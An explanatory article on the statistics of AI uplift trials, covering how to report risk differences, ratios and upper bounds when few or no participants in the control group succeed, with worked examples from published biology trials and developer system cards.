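# Reporting AI uplift trials when harmful outcomes are rare or absent in the control group

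## Uplift trials and why their control groups record so few events

An uplift trial is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how many in each group complete a task. People with access form the AI group, and those without it, who usually have only the internet, form the control group. Uplift is how much access to the AI system increases people's chance of completing a harmful task, or a safe task that stands in for one. Random assignment lets researchers attribute this increase to the system because skilled or determined people are no more likely to land in one group than in the other. In AI safety, researchers often run these trials to learn whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon.

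Researchers define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), authors at the research organisation RAND apply the term to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute links it to help for bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer because AI access did not improve performance in some uplift studies. They discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them. Fifteen were randomized trials, seven dealt at least in part with worst-case misuse, and the median sample was 110 people.

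The size of any uplift also depends on which tools the control group can use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as what a model adds over public tools alone, such as a search engine. Some developers use a different comparison. In a trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices spent five hours writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with Reflection's model Beam and others with another model, Kimi K3. This comparison can show whether one model helps more than the other, but without an internet-only group it cannot by itself support Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift.

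Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers choose a harmless task that calls on similar skills. Each participant who succeeds counts as one event. The term comes from medical statistics, where the event is often a death or a relapse. Success is likewise the bad outcome from the standpoint of safety, although the participant has done nothing wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) put safety first among their requirements for a task. It should involve no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake should create any. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein.

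### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which is the running example below. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet, and the AI group could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

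The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks. Three of these, which the team called the core sequence, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, the cells carried no human pathogens, and the team designed the tasks so that their products did not link up into one continuous procedure. Before the trial began, the team registered success at all three core tasks as its main outcome.

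Participants knew which group they were in because they could see whether they had a chatbot. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from, because two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before testing.

Keeping the control group free of AI takes some effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, points out that search engines now include AI in their results and that control participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network and prohibited participants from studying outside the sessions. Four of the 76 control participants still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

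Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence, and five of the 76 in the control group did.

### Why so few people succeed

Control groups record few events partly by design. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a good task is one that "very few to zero individuals in the control group" can complete. If most people succeed without AI, the AI group has little room to do better, and the trial could miss real uplift. By this standard, their own task was too easy. Within two attempts, three of five control participants completed all the steps, compared with four of five in the AI group, although staff had helped anyone who was stuck. The counts also depend on how success is defined. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended protein for only two people in the control group and three in the AI group.

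A task that stops nearly everyone in the control group may also stop nearly everyone with AI, which leaves little to compare. Something close to this happened in the 2025 trial, where far fewer participants completed the tasks than the team had planned for. Active Site, the research nonprofit behind the trial, attributes the low numbers to the difficulty of the tasks, the compressed timeframe and the participants' inexperience. The conditions were deliberately hard. Staff gave each participant a goal and safety training, but no protocol or instruction on the equipment. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked within the trial's 156 hours, but some procedures took several days.

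Counting only complete success lowers the numbers further. The chance of passing all three tasks is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second given the first, times the chance of passing the third given both. In the control group, about 55% succeeded at cell culture, 18% at DNA assembly and 12% at virus production. If success at each task were independent, these rates would multiply to about 1.2%, or one person in 76. Five people finished, because success at one task was linked to success at the others. This was partly because the team let people attempt virus production only after they had succeeded at cell culture, and probably also because people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others. Even so, far fewer people completed all three tasks than succeeded at cell culture, the easiest one.

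Events are therefore rare when a trial scores a long, difficult task as pass or fail, and many uplift studies avoid this problem by scoring something else. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured accuracy on sets of biology questions and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. Every participant contributes a score, which makes the statistics much easier. But answering questions about a procedure is quite different from carrying it out, so researchers still run laboratory trials despite their cost and low event counts.

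### Counts, rates and what a zero means

The result of a trial with a pass-or-fail outcome fits in a table with two rows and two columns of counts. In the usual notation x is the number of events in a group and n is the number of people in it, with a subscript 1 for the AI group and 0 for the control group. With the counts from Hong and colleagues filled in:

| | Events | No event | Group size | Observed rate |
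|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | x₁ = 4 | n₁ − x₁ = 73 | n₁ = 77 | x₁/n₁ = 5.2% |
| Control group | x₀ = 5 | n₀ − x₀ = 71 | n₀ = 76 | x₀/n₀ = 6.6% |

The group sizes include everyone the team randomized. Twenty-five people left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not completing the sequence. Without them, each group would have 64 people and the rates would be 6.3% and 7.8%. Statisticians usually prefer the full groups because people may drop out for reasons related to their group, so removing them can undo the balance that random assignment created.

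The observed rate in each group estimates a true rate, written p₁ for the AI group and p₀ for the control group. The true rate is the share of people who would succeed if researchers could run the same trial on an unlimited number of similar participants, so it can never be observed directly. With many events, the observed rate is usually close to the true rate in relative terms, but with only a handful it can easily be double or half the true rate. With no events, the observed rate is zero even though the true rate may not be.

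How often this happens is simple to work out. If each participant succeeds with probability p, then each fails with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)^n

provided that one person's result does not affect another's. Take a true control rate of 1% and a control group of 76. The chance of no events is 0.99 multiplied by itself 76 times, which is about 0.47. A task that one person in a hundred can do without AI would thus leave the control group empty in almost half of all trials of this size. In a trial of the median size that Paskov and colleagues report, with perhaps 55 people in the control group, it would do so about 58% of the time, and in a group of five, like the one at Los Alamos, about 95% of the time. A higher true rate makes a zero much less likely: at 5%, a group of 76 would record no event only about 2% of the time.

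Zero successes in the control group is evidence that the success rate is low, but not that the task is impossible without AI. The distinction matters because a 1% success rate still means about ten successes for every thousand people who try.

Statisticians describe this kind of uncertainty with a few standard terms:

- A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated trials, usually 95%. The 95% describes how the method performs over many trials. It is not the probability that the true value lies inside one particular interval.
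- A one-sided bound is a single upper or lower limit that puts all the permitted error on one side. It suits a safety question such as "how high could the success rate be?", where only one direction matters.
- A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI access made no difference. In the 2025 trial it was 0.759, which means that if nine people were going to finish whichever group they were in, chance would put four or more of them in the AI group about three times in four.
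- Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists.

Statistical power is low when events are rare. Suppose AI access doubles the true rate from 1% to 2% in a trial with the same group sizes. On average, the control group would record about 0.8 events and the AI group about 1.5. No test can reliably tell those counts apart, so the trial would nearly always miss a real doubling.

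### Three patterns of low counts

Trials with rare events produce three patterns, and the same statistic can behave quite differently in each.

| Pattern | AI group | Control group | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few events in both groups | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | Hong and colleagues |
| No events in the control group only | 3 of 77 | 0 of 76 | Invented |
| No events in either group | 0 of 77 | 0 of 76 | Invented |

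When both groups have a few events, every standard statistic can be computed, but it is easy to take the results too seriously. Two more completions in the AI group of the 2025 trial would have raised that group's rate to 7.8%, above the control group's 6.6%, and reversed the headline comparison. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change its own result.

When neither group has any events, the trial doesn't show whether AI helps or hinders. It does give a likely upper limit on the success rate in each group, which for some decisions is more useful than an estimate of AI's effect.

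Results are hardest to report when only the control group has zero events. From the raw counts, AI appears to have let people do something they could not otherwise do, but calculating how many times more likely it made success would require dividing by zero. The following sections use an invented trial as a worked example, in which 3 of 77 people succeed with AI and 0 of 76 succeed without it. These counts are not evidence about any AI system. The groups are the same size as those in the 2025 trial, so any difference between a method's results for the two trials comes from the event counts alone.

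## Risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio when the control rate is near zero

Researchers can compare two groups' success rates by subtracting one from the other or by dividing one by the other. The two methods can rank the same results in opposite orders, and when nobody in the control group succeeds, only the difference can be calculated. Medical statisticians use three standard measures, in which "risk" means the probability of an event. As before, p₁ and p₀ are the true success rates in the AI and control groups.

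- Risk difference = p₁ − p₀. This is the absolute uplift, in percentage points.
- Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀. This is the relative uplift, or how many times as likely success is with AI.
- Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance of success means odds of 0.25, or one success for every four failures.

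If AI access has no effect, the difference is 0 and both ratios are 1.

Suppose AI access raises the success rate on a hard task from 0.1% to 1% and on an easier task from 30% to 39%.

| | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 0.1% | 30% |
| Success rate with AI | 1% | 39% |
| Risk difference | 0.9 points | 9 points |
| Risk ratio | 10 | 1.3 |
| Odds ratio | 10.09 | 1.49 |

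The risk difference between the AI and control groups is ten times as large for the easier task as for the hard one, but the risk ratio is far larger for the hard task.

### When the odds ratio can stand in for the risk ratio

People often read an odds ratio as if it were a risk ratio. For the hard task this does no harm, because 10.09 is almost 10. For the easier task it turns an increase of 30% into one of 49%. A little algebra shows where the gap comes from:

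odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

The correction at the end of the formula is the failure rate without AI divided by the failure rate with it. When nearly everyone fails in both groups, both rates are close to 1, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. For the hard task the correction is 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. For the easier task it is 0.70 / 0.61, or about 1.15.

The odds ratio approximates the risk ratio only when success is rare in both groups, so a low control rate is not enough. If 1% of people succeed without AI and 50% succeed with it, the risk ratio is 50 but the odds ratio is 99. An uplift trial could produce rates like these if the model were very helpful.

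Researchers still use odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates effects in that form. An odds ratio also never implies a success rate above 100%, whereas a risk ratio of 10 applied to a base rate of 30% would imply 300%. In the 2025 laboratory trial, where 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without it, the choice between the two ratios hardly matters, since the risk ratio is 0.79 and the odds ratio is 0.78. The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points.

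### What a zero in the control group does

In the invented trial, 3 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 0 of 76 succeeded without it, so the observed risk difference is 3.9 percentage points. The risk ratio and odds ratio are undefined because both require dividing by zero, although some software prints infinity.

The ratios are also unstable when the control group has one or two successes. In the table, the AI group stays at 3 of 77 and only the control group changes.

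| Successes among 76 controls | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 points | no finite value | no finite value |
| 1 | 2.6 points | 2.96 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 3 | −0.1 points | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each extra success in the control group lowers the risk difference by 1.3 percentage points. The first lowers the risk ratio from infinity to about 3, and the second halves it.

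An infinite observed ratio is therefore weak evidence of a large effect. Suppose the true rates are 1% without AI and 2% with it, a true risk ratio of 2. About 37% of trials of this size would still report an infinite ratio, because the control group would record no events and the AI group would record at least one.

The ratio of failure rates avoids division by zero but makes the effect look small. In the invented trial, 96.1% of people fail with AI and 100% fail without it, a ratio of 0.96. Even for the hard task, where AI makes success ten times as likely, the ratio is 0.99.

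When neither group has any events, the risk ratio and odds ratio are both zero divided by zero, so either could take any value. The observed risk difference is 0, which is a usable estimate, but it needs an interval around it before anyone treats it as evidence that AI had no effect.

### Absolute or relative uplift

Whether the hard task or the easier one matters more depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how much extra harm to expect from it, and the risk difference leads there directly:

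expected extra harm = number of attempts × risk difference × harm per success

If a thousand people attempt the hard task, AI raises the expected number of successes from 1 to 10, an increase of 9. If a thousand attempt the easier task, AI raises the expected number from 300 to 390, an increase of 90. If every success is equally harmful, the uplift on the easier task does ten times as much harm, even though its risk ratio is only 1.3. But if each success at the hard task were a hundred times as harmful as one at the easier task, the 9 extra successes would do ten times as much harm as the 90.

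The risk ratio is more useful to someone choosing between restricting AI and spending on other defences. Taking AI away from everyone who uses it would prevent a share of their successes equal to 1 − 1/(risk ratio), which is 90% for the hard task and 23% for the easier one. At the easier task, 300 of the 390 successes would remain, so a government worried about that task would need defences that also work against people without AI.

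The main argument for the risk difference is that multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of additional events. The number of attempts is unknown, but this is a problem for any estimate of harm. A stronger objection is that the difference observed in a trial may not hold outside it. Governments worry less about undergraduates working alone for eight weeks than about better-funded or more experienced groups, which would have a different success rate without AI and could gain a different amount from it.

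The risk ratio may carry over better than the risk difference between groups with different base rates. Suppose a task has two stages, and AI doubles the chance of passing the first from 20% to 40% but doesn't affect the second. In a group with a 50% chance of passing the second stage, overall success rises from 10% to 20%. In a group with a 1% chance, it rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. The risk ratio is 2 in both groups, but the risk difference is 10 percentage points in the first and 0.2 in the second. If AI works like this, researchers could measure the ratio in people who succeed fairly often and apply it to people who rarely do.

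AI might instead give a complete working method to 0.9% of the people who would otherwise fail, however skilled they are. The risk difference would then be about 0.9 percentage points at all three base rates, but the risk ratio would be about 91 at a base rate of 0.01%, 10 at 0.1%, and 1.9 at 1%. Anyone who measured the ratio of 10 and applied it to the group with a 1% base rate would expect a success rate of 10%, when the real rate would be 1.9%.

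So the choice between the two measures partly depends on how AI helps, which a trial with no events in the control group can't show. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the risk ratio also can't exceed 1/p₀, which is 3.3 when 30% of people succeed without AI and 1,000 when 0.1% do. Large ratios are therefore possible only when the control rate is low, which is also when the trial's estimate of that rate has the largest relative error.

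For most decisions about risk, the risk difference is the better headline result because it can be calculated whatever the counts are and used to estimate expected harm. A ratio is worth adding when the control group has enough events to estimate one reliably. Researchers should always report the counts for both groups so that readers can calculate all three measures. Readers can't recover the rates from a ratio alone, since "ten times as likely" could mean a rise from one in a million to ten in a million.

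### Ratios of accuracy on biology questions

A low control rate can have a large effect on a ratio even when events are plentiful, as in the online study by Zhang and colleagues. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label this as an odds-ratio interval. They also report that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which gives a risk ratio of about 3.5. A risk ratio of 4.16 would have put accuracy with AI at about 21%. The figure is therefore probably an odds ratio, and "about three and a half times as accurate" is a safer description. With control accuracy held at 5%, the interval corresponds to risk ratios from about 2.4 to 5.3.

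The overall figure combines eight sets of questions and tasks that differed widely in difficulty. The table gives five tasks for which Zhang and colleagues report results for both groups. The differences and ratios come from the groups' average scores.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, evasion | 0% | 0% | 0 points | undefined |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
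| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, fragment | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The two ABC-Bench tasks involve writing code for biology problems, and Long-Form Virology is a long design exercise in several parts. The other two are sets of questions about laboratory work.

The Virology Capabilities Test had the largest ratio and the lowest control score above zero, but the smallest gain in percentage points of the three clear improvements. The fragment task had the largest gain, nearly three times as many points, but a smaller ratio because more people could do it without AI. A lower control score didn't always go with a higher ratio, since the fragment task had a higher control score and a higher ratio than the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. But only about 15 people attempted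 the fragment task, so one person's result could shift its ratio a great deal.

The Virology Capabilities Test probably has a strong influence on the overall figure too, as it supplied 60 of the 206 written questions, more than any other set. Its control score is low partly because participants had to pick every correct statement from a list and none of the wrong ones, so a nearly correct answer counted as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, and the AI group did better on that as well, so the improvement doesn't depend on the strict marking, though the size of the ratio may well do.

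In Long-Form Virology, the control group scored 58.2%, so even perfect scores in the AI group would have produced a ratio of only 1.7. Both groups had received the key research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the searching that AI could have helped with.

These rates also measure something different from event rates in a laboratory trial. Ten people answered all the written questions, switching between working with AI and without it, and another 47 did coding tasks, mostly one each. For the written questions, 5% is the share of answers that were right, not the share of people who could complete a harmful project, so neither the ratio nor the difference can be multiplied by a number of attackers.

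### Ratios of average scores

AI developers have also published ratios of average marks, which are even less like ratios of probabilities. Most of the public examples come from Anthropic. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric that gave marks for each important step. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the control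 group's and reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Those ratios depend heavily on a small control group. Anthropic gives the control average as 25% plus or minus 13 points. At the ends of that range, 12% and 38%, the same Opus 4 score would give ratios of about 5.3 and 1.7. A control average of 25% also caps the ratio at 4, so even perfect plans could not have reached the fivefold uplift that Anthropic had named as a sign of significant additional risk.

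A bigger problem is that a rubric has no natural zero, so the ratio changes when marks that everyone gets are added or removed. Suppose Deloitte had added ten marks to the existing hundred for something every participant got right. The Opus 4 group would have 73 marks and the control group 35, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 2.1. If instead ten of the existing marks had been for something everyone got right, removing them would leave 53 and 15, a ratio of 3.5. The participants' plans would be the same in each case. The difference stays at 38 marks, which makes it a little more robust, but it still doesn't measure a difference in risk.

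Success in the real world also requires getting every essential step right, while an average score gives credit for each step separately. Every participant in the trial had at least one critical failure, including those with Opus 4. In its system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says of a similar trial that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. If that is also true here, and the event is defined as producing a workable plan, every group had zero events. The risk difference is then 0 and the risk ratio is undefined, although the ratio of average scores is 2.53.

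The score ratio can also understate the ratio of success probabilities. If a project had ten independent steps, and a person's chance of getting each step right equaled their group's average score, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 1% with Opus 4 (0.63¹⁰) and about one in a million without it (0.25¹⁰). The ratio of success rates would be about 10,000. Real steps are not independent and this is only an illustration, but it shows that a score ratio of 2.5 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the ratio of probabilities.

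The later trial, for Opus 4.5, shows how the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and Deloitte again designed the rubric. Anthropic's description of the trial gives no group sizes. Participants averaged 66.8% with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic compares with 49.8% for people who used Opus 4 in an earlier trial. Each trial's ratio uses that trial's own control group because the experts had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the earlier one, and the extra time also helped the control group.

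| | Score with AI | Control score (implied) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 trial | 49.8% | about 27% | about 22 points | 1.82 |
| Opus 4.5 trial | 66.8% | about 34% | about 33 points | 1.97 |

The ratio rose by only 8% from one model to the next, while the difference rose by almost half, so a reader who saw only the ratios would conclude that the newer model was barely more helpful. The difference suggests a clearer improvement, though some of it could reflect the extra time. Average critical failures also fell, from 8.4 to 5.8 out of a possible 18, but a protocol with nearly six is still very unlikely to work. Neither measure shows whether the chance of writing a workable protocol changed.

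Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls trials based on written work "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. Because the control group was so successful, the risk ratio could not have been much above 1, however good the model was.

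## How high the true rate can be when a group has no events

A group with no events can still have a true rate above zero, but a high rate is implausible because the chance that all n people fail, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as the true rate p rises. An upper bound is the highest value of p that could plausibly have produced no events.

### The exact upper bound

By convention, statisticians treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The bound is therefore the rate at which an empty group has exactly a 5% chance:

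(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a control group of 76, 0.05^(1/76) is about 0.961, so the upper bound on the true rate is 3.9%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of trials this size would have no events. Every rate from 0% to 3.9% is compatible with the result.

This is a one-sided 95% bound, not a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3.9%, which would take a Bayesian calculation.

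| Group size | Exact one-sided 95% bound | 3/n | Upper end of exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 76 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

A group of five, the size of each group in the Los Alamos pilot, could record no events even if the true rate were 45%. Bringing the bound below 1% takes a group of at least 299 people with no events, and bringing it below 0.1% takes at least 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many people, so a laboratory trial is unlikely ever to show that a success rate is below one in a thousand.

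The upper bound after zero events depends only on the group size and the confidence level, so researchers can calculate it before they recruit anyone. For this reason, Carter and Woolson (2004) recommend it in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for planning small medical studies. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes 0.05 to 0.01 in the formula and increases the bound for 76 people from 3.9% to 5.9%.

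When people drop out, it is less obvious which group size to use. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 76 people started in the control group and 64 stayed. If a control group with those numbers had recorded no events, the upper bound on the true rate would be 3.9% based on everyone who started, but 4.6% based on those who stayed. The second figure is more relevant to a reader worried about people who persist for eight weeks.

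### The rule of three

The third column of the table is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three.

The shortcut is inaccurate in small groups because ln(1 − p) is no longer close to −p. With two people it gives an impossible 150%, with 10 it gives 30% instead of 26%, and with 30 it is only half a percentage point too high. Because it always overestimates the exact bound, it never makes a group look safer than the exact bound would.

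The rule became well known through a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) brought it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for groups of more than 30.

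Medical researchers also use the rule in reverse, to work out how large a trial must be. Onakpoya notes in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand.

A more intuitive version of the rule, from *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005), is that after no events among n patients, three events among another n are still quite possible. If the true rate were at the upper bound of 3.9%, a second group of 76 would have about three successes on average. The invented trial has nearly these counts, with 0 successes out of 76 in one group and 3 out of 77 in the other, so the difference between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks.

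### One-sided and two-sided limits

Many statistical programs report a two-sided interval by default, and its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its upper end is the true rate at which a group of n people would have a 2.5% chance of having no events, or 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, give the shortcut 3.69/n, which extends the rule of three that Jovanovic and Levy had examined a year earlier. For 76 people with no events, the upper end is 4.7%, compared with a one-sided bound of 3.9%.

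A 95% confidence interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When a group has no events, the lower end is 0%, which can't be above the true rate, so only the upper end can be wrong. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide to the company's statistics software, explains that the interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence.

Either limit is valid, but a report has to state which one it gives. Otherwise, a reader could compare 4.7% from one trial with 3.9% from another and conclude that the second task was harder, when both trials recorded 0 of 76. Readers can check a result written as "0 of 76; exact one-sided 95% upper bound 3.9%". Researchers should also choose which limit to report before seeing the data.

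### Three intervals for a single rate

The interval that most introductory textbooks teach is the Wald interval, which uses a normal (bell-shaped) approximation:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √[observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n]

The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary from trial to trial. When the observed rate is zero, the estimated variation is also zero, so the margin after the ± sign is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies that success is impossible, and the interval would be the same after one failure as after 76.

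The Wald interval is still unreliable when a group has only a few events. For 3 of 77, it runs from −0.4% to 8.2%, even though a success rate can't be negative. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on medical safety studies, concludes that such approximate methods are unusable with no events and inaccurate with only a few, and recommends the exact binomial calculation in both cases.

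Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the usual textbook warnings about small counts are not much use. One common rule requires at least five expected events, but that number depends on the true rate, which the researcher is trying to estimate. More data doesn't reliably help either. At a true rate of 0.5%, a 95% Wald interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 people but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

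The **Clopper–Pearson interval**, often called the exact interval, avoids the normal approximation by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. Its two ends come from separate calculations:

1. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of seeing the observed count or fewer is 2.5%.
2. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of seeing the observed count or more is 2.5%. If there were no events, the lower end is 0%.

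For 0 of 76, "the observed count or fewer" can only mean zero, so the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate p that solves (1 − p)^76 = 0.025. The interval is 0% to 4.7%, and 4.7% is the two-sided limit from the previous section. The exact one-sided bound uses the same method but puts all 5% at the upper end, so it solves (1 − p)^76 = 0.05.

The **Wilson interval** keeps the normal approximation but changes how it measures variation. For each candidate rate p, it uses the variation that would exist if p were true. A candidate stays in the interval if

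|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With an observed rate of zero, the left side is just p. Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives np ≤ 3.84(1 − p), because 1.96² is 3.84. Rearranging gives

p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

When none of 76 people has an event, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84 / (76 + 3.84), so the interval is 0% to 4.8%. Hong and colleagues used Wilson intervals for the success rate in each group of the 2025 trial.

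| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 76 (invented control group) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 4.8% | 0% to 4.7% |
| 3 of 77 (invented AI group) | −0.4% to 8.2% | 1.3% to 10.8% | 0.8% to 11.0% |
| 4 of 77 (2025 AI group) | 0.2% to 10.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% | 1.4% to 12.8% |
| 5 of 76 (2025 control group) | 1.0% to 12.2% | 2.8% to 14.5% | 2.2% to 14.7% |

### Are exact intervals too cautious?

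Statisticians agree the Wald interval is bad but disagree about what should replace it. A Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The percentage is usually higher than 95% because events come in whole numbers, which makes exactly 95% rarely possible. If the true rate is 1% in a group of 76, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains it in 99.3% of trials, the Wilson interval in 95.9%, and the Wald interval in only 53%, mainly because the group so often has no events.

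Agresti and Coull averaged this coverage over every possible true rate. In groups of 50, the average was 96.9% for the exact interval, 95.2% for Wilson and 90.1% for Wald. They argue that most people who read "95%" expect a method to be right about 95% of the time, not at least 95% in the worst case, and that a method which exceeds 95% produces wider intervals. Brown and colleagues call the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the guarantee. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) documents that researchers have kept using exact intervals anyway.

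The Wilson interval can miss the true rate too often when that rate is very low, as it often is in uplift trials. Agresti and Coull found that with groups of 100, the interval's coverage drops to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.2%. The misses happen when a trial records an event by luck and the interval starts above the true rate. This error overstates the danger in the AI group, but in the control group it makes success without AI look more common than it is, which could hide uplift.

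Several statisticians defended guaranteed coverage in comments published with the article by Brown and colleagues. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage and too little as equally bad. They also pointed out that other exact methods keep the guarantee with narrower intervals than Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues replied that those intervals were still up to 8–10% wider on average than the ones they recommended, and that most statistical models are only approximately true in any case.

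The defenders' argument is stronger for safety claims than for most uses of statistics. If a developer wrongly says that a success rate is below some limit, the harm falls on the public, whereas a slightly wide interval mostly makes the developer's claim less impressive. But using an upper bound as the control group's rate can hide uplift. In the invented trial, the AI group's observed rate and the control group's upper bound are both 3.9%, so anyone who used that bound as a "conservative" estimate of the control rate would conclude that AI had provided no uplift.

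*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar objection, warning that cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. This commonly happens when people multiply bounds. If a project has two essential stages, and researchers test each on a different group of 76 people and see no successes, the upper bound for each stage is 3.9%. Multiplying these bounds gives a limit of about 0.15% on the chance of passing both stages. But if both rates were really 3.9%, the chance of seeing no successes in either group would be only about 0.25%, far below the 5% that the bound is supposed to allow. The largest product of two rates that leaves a 5% chance of that result is about 0.04%. Both limits assume that passing one stage doesn't make passing the other more likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this compounding of pessimism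 as a shortcoming of the rule of three. A bound shows how high a rate could be, but calculating expected harm requires the full range of plausible rates.

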